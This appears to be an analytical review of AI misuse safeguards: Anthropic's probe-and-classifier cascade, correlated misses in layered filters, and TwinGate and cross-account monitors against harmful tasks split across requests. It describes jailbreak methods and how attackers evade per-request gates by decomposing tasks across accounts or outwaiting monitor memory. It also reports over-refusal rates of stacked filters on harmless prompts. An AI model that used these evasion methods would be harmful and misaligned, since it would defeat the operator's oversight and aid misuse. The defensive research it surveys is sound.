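Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier.

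Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible, but the stored exchanges can't confirm it, since none of the attacks in them targeted the probe. Natural-sounding rewording did get many harmful requests past Kramár and colleagues' probe.

When the probe's score crosses its threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

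z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means an exchange is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8 and the reply continues. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.85 and the system blocks the exchange, even though the classifier scored it as probably harmless. In Kramár and colleagues' gate, by contrast, the second model alone determines the outcome in doubtful cases.

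The team combined the scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on the stored exchanges, the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone or than two separate classifiers did together.

### An amber tier the user never sees

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, that makes:

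- 945,000 green exchanges, which only the probe checks;
- 55,000 amber exchanges, which the second classifier also checks;
- 500 exchanges that move from amber to red.

About 99% of amber exchanges therefore end in a normal answer from the same model. Anthropic compares the step to escalating a request to a manager. The user gets no warning and has no reason to know that a second check took place. This makes amber much less of a burden here than under fallback or an identity check, where a false alarm affects the user. Attackers also learn less, because when they get an answer, they can't easily tell whether the request was green or barely passed the second check.

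The two-stage check applies its lower threshold to the probe's score and its upper threshold to the combined score, whereas a single-score gate applies both thresholds to the same score. An exchange can be rated red only after it has been rated amber. Because an exchange with a low probe score skips the second classifier, the lower threshold has to be set cautiously low, and the system escalates about 110 exchanges for each one it refuses.

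### What the cascade costs

Let c1 and c2 be the costs of running each stage on one exchange, and let f be the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is

C = c1 + f · c2

In the early version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges:

C = 0.33 · c2 + 0.10 · c2 = 0.43 · c2

The cascade therefore used a little under half as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that compute, so escalating fewer exchanges could have saved at most the remaining 23%. Larger savings would have required a first stage that used less compute.

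With the probe, c1 is close to zero and f is 0.055:

C ≈ 0.055 · c2

This is about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The total depends almost entirely on f, which makes a wider amber tier practical. If the operator lowered the first threshold until the probe escalated 11% of exchanges, the compute would double but still be only a ninth of what checking everything would take. Anthropic puts the whole system's extra compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, so doubling it would add about one more percentage point. The second classifier would wrongly flag some of the newly escalated exchanges too, so refusals would probably rise a little.

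The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' figures for all four systems, with the compute for the separate filters set to 100.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
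| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about an eighth of the compute of the earlier cascade and less than a fortieth of that of the exchange classifier. Escalation accounts for only part of the second reduction, because newer models and more efficient software had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute to about a third of the original exchange classifier's.

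The improvement in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the separate filters in the table are a later version that refused only 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses more queries than the two systems before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, so the true false positive rate may be slightly lower.

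### Red-teaming the final system

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, so the one they found must have worked on six or seven. That vulnerability is not a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, but it would still give an attacker most of what the testers asked for. CNAS (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, calls the result impressive but notes that testers still found non-universal jailbreaks.

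One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with confidence. If vulnerabilities occur independently and at random, a system only as robust as the earlier cascade would yield at most one in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time, and a system only as robust as the separate filters would do so about 12% of the time. The final system is therefore probably more robust than the separate filters, but the test can't show that it improves on the cascade. The test is stronger evidence that Anthropic could make the check use far less compute without an obvious loss of robustness.

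The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The systems also guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little because the earlier paper found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

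A more serious limit is that the attackers chose to take part and could stop whenever the reward no longer seemed worth the effort. Their 1,736 hours amount to roughly one person's working year, and a government or a well-funded group could put in far more. The earlier cascade shows that this can matter. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got every question answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

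Anthropic reports that government teams from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, also produced an effective universal jailbreak, which the company is using to improve its safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI announced what it believed was the first successful automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers.

Anthropic also ran the bounty tests. It chose the questions, defined what counted as a serious vulnerability and built the grader. All of the paper's authors work there. The paper passed peer review at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but peer review doesn't involve rerunning a bounty programme. The grader could err in either direction. In the first bounty, red-teamers scored points with long, rambling answers that Sharma and colleagues thought were much less useful than an unguarded model's, so some of the partial successes were probably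 less serious than they looked.

Every test concerned weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic's standing bounty, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, covers only biological questions. Few ordinary users need detailed help with these subjects, so a gate can be strict without refusing many people. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the filters on Claude Fable 5 to this line of work, but that model's gate must also screen cybersecurity requests, where harmless and harmful work look much more alike.

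Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifiers are enough by themselves. Sharma and colleagues expected further testing to expose more weaknesses and recommended monitoring for new jailbreaks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes one form of monitoring, in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds and gives it a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, the assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be very high for a gate that refuses requests, but it's easier to accept when a flag only leads to a review. The assessment happens too late to block the answer, but it can help Anthropic find the user and repair the gate. The 78% and 94% measure agreement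 with another classifier, so they don't measure how many attacks both miss.

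## Layered filters: when a second check adds protection

A second filter makes a gate harder to jailbreak only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. The usual argument for layering filters, an approach called defence in depth that Anthropic also uses, depends on the filters' misses being unrelated. In that case, two filters that each miss one attack in ten should together miss one in a hundred. Recent measurements suggest that the misses are often related.

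### Independent and correlated misses

Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of attacks and that either one can block a request. If their misses are independent, an attack that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second, and the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the same attacks beat both filters, the pair misses 10% and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

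joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9%·ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint rate of 5.5%, so the second filter stops 45% of what the first one misses, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

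Adding a second filter can block more harmless requests. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of them, the pair blocks about 2% when the errors are independent and 1% when both filters flag the same requests. Overlapping errors therefore affect fewer harmless users, but they weaken security because attacks that get past one filter are more likely to get past the other.

The results differ if the second filter sees only what the first has flagged, as in an amber tier with a second check, because the gate then blocks an attack only if both filters catch it. If each filter independently misses 10% of attacks, the gate lets through 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of them, but it wrongly blocks only 0.01% of harmless requests. This kind of second check mainly protects harmless users. It improves security indirectly, by letting the operator set the first filter's threshold much lower, as Anthropic did in Constitutional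 Classifiers++. The studies below mostly concern the other arrangement, in which any layer can block a request by itself.

### Similar filters miss similar things

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers miss the same action in gates that check what an AI agent proposes to do, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a gate should block. One layer used 174 fixed rules that look for text patterns, and the others used language models as judges.

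Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses had been independent, about 6 actions would have got past both, but 29 did. The rules missed 13.4%. When Yang paired the rules with one of those two judges, 7 actions got past both, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent.

Using a judge from a different company hardly helped. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with one another. Some of this overlap arises because certain actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimates that share at 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

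A filter's accuracy on its own also poorly predicted how much protection it added to other filters. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but they caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed.

Yang's results also depend heavily on the amber tier. The judges could answer "review", which refers an action to a human, and GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviewers would stop all 47 and 9.8% if they would stop none. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether he counted "review" as a catch, and counting it as one favored GPT-5.5 each time.

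The study is a single-author preprint, and its main test sets come from the project that built the rules. The rule layer missed 53% of harmful actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which the rules were not written for. On another team's data, every layer missed most of the harmful actions, and the rules' misses overlapped more with the judges', about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The study also did not test attacks adapted to the gates. Anyone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched, so the two layers' misses may not stay nearly independent against a determined attacker.

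### Seven safeguards against three kinds of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attacks, on chat models instead of agents. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. Five of the safeguards can block a prompt:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable;
- a simpler statistical check for odd-looking tokens;
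- a guard model with 8 billion parameters;
- a probe on one of the model's middle layers;
- a probe on an early layer.

The other two change how the model answers. One adds a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other runs several slightly scrambled copies of a request and returns an answer from the majority. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable thresholds so that each filter blocked 1% of a set of ordinary instructions.

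The table shows the share of prompts that each blocking safeguard stopped. Plain prompts are the unaltered requests. Suffix prompts all end with the same added string, and fluent prompts are natural-sounding versions that an automated search produced.

| Safeguard | Plain | Suffix | Fluent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Odd-token check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
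| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The likelihood filter blocks improbable text, so it stopped every prompt with the near-gibberish suffix and none of the fluent ones. An operator who tested it only with suffixes would think it stopped every jailbreak.

With no safeguard, Vicuna gave a harmful answer in 74% of attempts using the fluent attack. Five of the seven safeguards left that rate between 72% and 75%, and the scrambled copies lowered it to 65%. The guard model provided nearly all the protection, lowering the rate to 3%.

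Even the guard model's result depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, attacks succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, despite having only about a thirtieth as many tries as the first method. Rewriting was less successful than the first method against each of the other six safeguards.

### Three ways to measure diversity

Two safeguards are diverse here if they fail on different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this in three ways, and none of the results can replace another.

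They first attacked each safeguard separately and compared the lists of behaviours that got through. Among safeguards other than the guard model, correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, mostly because some behaviours are easier to get out of Vicuna than others. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model correlated at 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026. Controlling for how hard each behaviour was to elicit removed 71% of the overlap.

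Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, the situation the formula describes. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked a single prompt. The researchers therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts to identify layers that change nothing.

The third measure is the success rate of an attack on the whole pipeline. With the guard model removed, attacks on the other six safeguards together succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six alone. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted about 14%, which is too low because it counts the model's own resistance six times. A more careful estimate counted only the behaviours that got past every safeguard in its separate test, and predicted 47%. The four pairs that Alotaibi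 and Ahmed attacked as pipelines did no better than the stronger member of each pair.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the layers, but chance could explain much of it. An attack that relies on random search will fail on some behaviours in one run and succeed on them in the next, so requiring success in several runs lowers the estimate even when the safeguards do nothing. If two runs on the unprotected model each succeeded on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. The estimates for the four pairs were between 59% and 67%.

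The evidence that safeguards interact is much stronger for harmless requests. Of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The pipeline of all seven safeguards refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the pipeline refused 398 (99.5%), compared with 16% for Vicuna alone. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline requests, so an operator would see lower refusal rates, but a gate that refuses nearly all borderline requests is of little use for dual-use work.

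The models are old and small, which limits the results. Vicuna is so easy to jailbreak that its weaknesses dominate the comparison. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama 2, another 2023 model of the same size that refuses more readily, and attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only 15% of the time. The correlation between repeated runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too unstable to support comparisons. Current frontier models are likely to resist these attacks even better, so the method would probably reveal even less about them. The probes' results also depend on the model they read. The middle-layer probe blocked none of the fluent prompts on Vicuna but about half on Llama 2. The three filters that read only the prompt had the same block rates on both models, so the table's contrast between suffix and fluent attacks depends less on the model's age.

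### Combining filters before and after the model

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, looked for combinations of defences that work well in practice. They tested 19 attacks and 15 defences at three stages: guards that screen the prompt, changes to the prompt such as an added safety reminder, and guards that screen the prompt and reply together. To keep the number of tests manageable, they chose five attacks that worked well on unprotected models and ran them against combinations of defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Each harmful goal was attempted between 5 and 80 times, depending on the attack, and counted as reached if any attempt succeeded.

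Changing the prompt helped least, with the best combination of changes reducing attack success by an average of 30.5%. Screening prompts with WildGuard alone reduced it by 79.9%, and adding Prompt Guard 2, a classifier about eighty times smaller, increased the reduction to 86.7%. Among the output guards, combining Llama Guard and WildGuard reduced attack success by 83.7%, but adding two more guard models improved that by only four points.

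A weak filter could still be useful if it caught attacks that another filter missed. A likelihood filter by itself reduced average attack success by only 19.2%. It cut the success rate of one suffix attack on Vicuna from 93% to 1% but left the other four attacks about as successful as before, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's results would suggest. Prompt Guard 2 was poor against that suffix attack, so adding the likelihood filter raised its average reduction in attack success from 54.0% to 69.6%.

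Luo and Han's results also show that a second stage can help a lot against one attack and not at all against another. The table shows how many of 100 goals each of two attacks reached on Vicuna. The last column is the product of the two separate rates, which is only a rough guide because each goal had many attempts.

| Attack | Input guards only | Output guards only | Both | If independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
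| A language model rewrites the request | 48 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| A fixed template disguises the request | 19 | 56 | 20 | 11 |

The two stages performed close to what we would expect if they failed independently against rewritten requests, but the output guards added no protection beyond the input guards against the template. The pattern was similar but milder for GPT-3.5, where attacks reached 16 goals through both stages, compared with 21 through the input guards alone.

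Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences. The lightest uses two input guards, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard. The middle one replaces WildGuard with a larger OpenAI guard model and adds two output guards. The heaviest adds a safety reminder and a third output guard to the middle one. They tested all three on two newer small models with 200 harmful goals, most of them new, and 250 harmless prompts designed to look risky. Without the defences, neither model refused any of the harmless prompts.

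| Model and defences | Average reduction in attack success | Success of the best attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini, lightest | 90.4% | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, middle | 92.3% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, heaviest | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lightest | 84.8% | 57.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, middle | 96.1% | 13.0% | 7.2% |
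| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, heaviest | 96.3% | 16.5% | 8.0% |

The lightest combination, with two input guards, did almost as well as the others on average, but an attacker can choose the strongest attack. The best of the five still reached 57% of the goals on Gemini through those two guards. The output guards made a large difference here, but they also raised the share of harmless prompts refused from one in eighty to roughly one in thirteen.

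Luo and Han describe many of those refusals as extreme boundary cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. They also measured the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, which fell most with the lightest combination, by 6.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.1% on Gemini. Input guards can only make an answer worse by blocking it, so this pair was probably refusing ordinary requests that the false-positive test, with its 250 risky-looking prompts, missed.

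Luo and Han tested the newer models with the same five attacks they had used to choose the defences. They acknowledge that selecting attacks by testing them on unprotected models may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences, and they tested only single messages. The results are good evidence about which filters complement each other against known attacks, but much weaker evidence about how the filters would perform against an attacker who studies the gate.

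### Designing a layered gate

The best-supported advice is to test the whole pipeline on both harmful and harmless requests. The jump from 60 to 83 refused prompts is hard to explain without interactions between the layers, even if no company would sell a set of safeguards like that one. The security gap that Alotaibi and Ahmed found may be due in large part to chance, but *STACK* offers a separate reason to test attacks on the whole pipeline. In that paper, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that layered pipelines can be much weaker against attackers who target the layers in turn than against ordinary attacks.

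It follows from the arithmetic that layers should fail on different inputs, but it's harder to predict which ones will. Yang's data support mixing kinds of filter over mixing vendors, and Luo and Han's support screening both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic combines a probe with a classifier because the two tend to make different mistakes, which fits the same pattern. But Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't tell which of their pairs were more diverse, and the template attack beat the input and output guards on many of the same goals. An operator can use these findings to draw up a shortlist, then measure how many attacks each candidate catches that the existing layers miss.

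Hiding which layer blocked a request plausibly adds protection, but there is less evidence for this. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a post about their study, that their main result assumes the attacker knows which layer blocked the request. According to the post, some current systems reveal this information but could withhold it. Withholding it is therefore a sensible precaution, but this doesn't show how much it helps, and neither Alotaibi and Ahmed nor Luo and Han tested it.

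Even if every refusal uses the same message, the timing can reveal which layer blocked the request, since a reply that stops partway points to an output filter. Holding every reply until all checks finish would remove that clue but lengthen the wait. A vague message also leaves an honest user unsure whether to rephrase the question, apply for trusted access or give up.

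## TwinGate and the problem of harmful tasks split across requests

A gate that judges each request separately can label every piece of a split task correctly and still help the attacker, who combines the answers outside the model. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a harmless project. Someone designing a robot could ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in three separate chats without mentioning the robot.

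Adding more filters that check one request at a time won't solve this, because the existing filters already classify each request correctly. The answer to each request is harmful only because of what the user will combine it with, and the text of the request doesn't contain that information.

Attackers have already used this method. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. Their software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

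A limited answer, the mildest amber response, may not help much either. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful tasks into neutral-sounding questions and gave them to eight models, which answered about 90% of the questions without refusal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but its answers were still useful when recombined.

### Splitting and gradual escalation

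Gradual escalation within one conversation is easier to catch than a task split across accounts. In gradual escalation, each step builds on the last and the harmful content eventually appears, so a gate that scores the whole conversation has the evidence it needs, though it may still misclassify the conversation. The pieces of a split task don't build on one another and can arrive in any order.

An attacker can split a harmful task within one conversation or across accounts. Brown and colleagues tested both methods on difficult security exercises, using a monitor that read one conversation at a time. At modest false positive rates, the monitor caught nearly all the attacks that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

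### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco, a networking and security company, measured how well 15 closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, withstand attacks inside a conversation. Each model also received the same 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. In the multi-turn test, the attacker adapted to the model's replies and made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

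Every attempt has a yes-or-no label for whether the attacker achieved the objective. Conley and Chang took the labels from Cisco's evaluation data without rechecking them, and they don't report how much of the labelling was automated. The table shows attack success rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
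| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were almost level on single prompts, but Nova had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. GPT-5.4 was close to Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but more than twice as vulnerable over several turns. It also did worse over several turns than its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, which both had rates of about 12%.

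All three Nova models had success rates 26 to 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. Conley and Chang offer no explanation. The gap may reflect different subject matter as well as the extra turns, since the single-turn results include categories such as hate speech and profanity, while the multi-turn results include murder and attempts to extract hidden prompts.

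Small differences in the multi-turn ranking also mean little. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so a rate of 12% has a margin of error of roughly three points either way. The true margin is probably wider because the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and attacks within a conversation are unlikely to be independent. The differences between Nova 2 Lite, Gemini and Grok are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

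Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters companies add to their products, so the results measure how much a gate would have to catch. In *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it and that the base model sets the floor for any product. That is reasonable if she means that a gate adds to whatever the model already refuses. But a gate can greatly lower the attack success rate, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

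### How TwinGate links requests

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a defence against harmful tasks split across accounts. It assumes that the gate sees a single stream of anonymous requests, with the attacker's pieces scattered among those of many other users. The gate gets no account names, session records or network addresses, because an attacker can easily change all three.

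TwinGate therefore has to link requests by their text alone. It uses two encoders, small models that turn a text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that software can measure how similar two texts are. One encoder compares what the texts literally say. Sun, Li and colleagues trained the other to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, even when the pieces have little in common on the surface. Each new request goes through these steps:

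1. Compare its literal meaning with that of every stored request. If the closest match is above a threshold, repeat the decision made on that earlier request.
2. Otherwise, compare its likely purpose with that of every stored request. If the closest match is above a second threshold, block the new request.
3. If neither match is close enough, allow it.
4. Store both vectors and the decision.

The training for the second encoder uses this error for each harmful piece i:

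L_i = −(1/|P|) Σ log [exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i·z_j / τ)]

Here z is a text's vector, and P is the set of other pieces of the same task in the training batch. The outer sum runs over each p in P, the inner sum over every other text j in the batch, and τ is a constant. The error falls as piece i moves closer to the rest of its task and further from everything else. Harmless requests appear only in the inner sum, so training pushes harmful pieces away from them but never pulls harmless requests together. When Sun, Li and colleagues clustered harmless tasks the same way as harmful ones, performance collapsed.

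TwinGate's training data also included each original harmful request. Two pieces of a request may seem unrelated to each other, but both are related to the full task, which gives them a common point to move towards. Without the original requests, TwinGate did substantially worse.

Under these rules, the first piece of a task always gets through, because there is nothing to match it with. Although TwinGate has two thresholds, it has no amber tier and either allows or blocks each request. It can block a request without having judged any earlier one harmful if two requests are close enough together, so when two strangers ask for different pieces of the same task, it may refuse the second. After a refusal, it also refuses anyone who asks nearly the same question, because it repeats its earlier decision.

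### TwinGate's results and running cost

The dataset contains more than 3.62 million requests. They come from 603,842 standalone harmless questions, 250,625 harmless tasks split into pieces and 8,681 harmful tasks split in the same way. The same three language models split the harmless and harmful tasks, so that TwinGate couldn't learn to tell them apart by writing style instead of purpose. All the pieces of a task went into the same part of the data, so the final test used only tasks TwinGate hadn't seen.

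TwinGate detected more than 76% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate nearly 100 times as high at the same detection rate. TwinGate's rate could still mean up to 2,000 wrongly blocked requests per million harmless ones. A task counted as detected if TwinGate blocked any one of its pieces, although the attacker might already have answers to the others or be able to reword the blocked one.

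On a smaller test set, the first block came on average at piece 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Sun, Li and colleagues tried requiring more than one close match before blocking:

| Matches required | Harmful tasks detected | Average position of first block |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

TwinGate's computing overhead is modest for a defence that stores other people's requests. With four data-centre graphics processors and a million stored requests, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for larger guard models on the same hardware. It completed 99% of checks in under 300 milliseconds.

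Memory is a tighter limit. One processor could hold vectors for about six million requests before TwinGate slowed sharply. At 1,700 requests per second, that is about an hour of traffic, so an attacker could wait until earlier requests were no longer stored. Sun, Li and colleagues tested this by spacing the pieces of a task as far apart as possible. To save room, they merged similar old requests. Detection held up well with storage for only a quarter of the traffic. At that ratio, the same processor would cover about four hours, and covering a longer period would need more hardware.

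In tests of adaptive attacks, an automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. Rewording the pieces of the harmful task raised the rate to 16%, and an attacker with a full copy of TwinGate reached 18%. More attempts didn't help, partly because TwinGate stored the failed ones and used them to recognise later pieces. Attackers also failed to make TwinGate block ordinary users by filling its memory with misleading requests.

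### When harmless users ask for the same pieces

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, is much less encouraging. It points out that three people might each ask for one piece of a task, or one person might ask for all three pieces through separate accounts. If the service can't link the accounts, the traffic looks identical in both cases, so a gate must treat the three strangers exactly as it treats the attacker, however well it understands the requests.

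They calculated what this costs. Suppose that 91 harmful tasks have 365 pieces in total, and that one harmless user also asks for each piece. The gate can stop a task by withholding one necessary piece, but it must then refuse the harmless user as well. Stopping all 91 tasks means refusing at least 91 of the 365 harmless users, or 25%. More generally, if the attacker gets one try at each piece,

lowest possible attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

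where B is the number of harmless requests the gate blocks on average and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. A limit of 1% on false positives gives B = 3.65 in this example, so attacks would still succeed at least 96% of the time.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defence, on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. TwinGate stopped no attacks within these limits. When they adjusted it to meet only the 1% limit, it blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated traffic. The best practical defence within both limits let 97.6% of attacks through. Even a policy given exact information about what every request provided had to block 22% of the matching harmless requests to stop all the attacks.

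The two papers' results conflict less than they appear to. The first test contained plenty of harmless traffic, but the researchers hadn't designed it to match the pieces of the attackers' tasks. The second deliberately used tasks in which every piece had at least ten harmless counterparts, which made them especially hard to defend against. TwinGate was also worse than most of the other methods at telling the programming pieces from unrelated requests, so unfamiliar material probably explains some of its failure. Its performance in practice would depend on how often ordinary users ask for the same pieces, which public data don't show.

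### Conversations, accounts and logs

Scoring the whole conversation is the least intrusive remedy, because the model has to process that text anyway. It is a sensible defence against gradual escalation, but a monitor may still react at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors that followed an agent's actions raised their first flag during the harmful part of a split task in only 33% to 50% of cases. They also flagged cases where the model had refused, so a person could be suspected over a request that produced nothing.

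Tracking accounts lets the gate connect separate conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defence that records each user's past requests and blocks the user once those requests together give enough evidence of misuse. Each user is judged on their own requests, not on those of strangers who asked similar questions. But even correctly linked requests don't show why the user made them. A security researcher may need all the same information as an attacker, and a more complete record makes the two look more alike. An identity check is therefore a better response than an automatic block.

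Attackers can get around account tracking by opening more accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues found that account history still helps if harmless users keep stable accounts and attackers use new ones. In their most favourable case, blocking certain requests from new accounts stopped every single-try attack but also blocked 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. That share was 17.5% when every harmless user was new as well. Attackers who could try twice succeeded 37% of the time even in the favourable case, so the operator would also need to make it harder to retry and to open new accounts. Payment or identity checks could do this, but they reduce privacy and shut out some legitimate users.

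A service can also look for patterns across accounts without assuming that one person controls them. Brown and colleagues' monitor groups similar conversations and sends suspicious groups to a language model, which reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. This works much like an amber tier, except that other people's activity can trigger the second check. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, it caught 66% of distributed attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.5% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate.

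That is a useful gain, but 1.5% is a lot of wrongly interrupted conversations. The advantage also narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and real services have a far higher proportion of it than this test did. Six red-teamers with full access to the monitor attacked successive versions for two months. They found that changes in vocabulary could scatter related pieces across groups, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in memory and cause false positives. Brown and colleagues revised the monitor in response. They also found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar attempts under different accounts.

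Cross-account checks require a service to compare requests from people who have done nothing suspicious. TwinGate stores vectors instead of full conversations, but these still contain some information about what each person asked. Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the vectors indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles. Deleting them sooner protects users better, but it also means attackers don't have to wait as long for their earlier requests to be forgotten.

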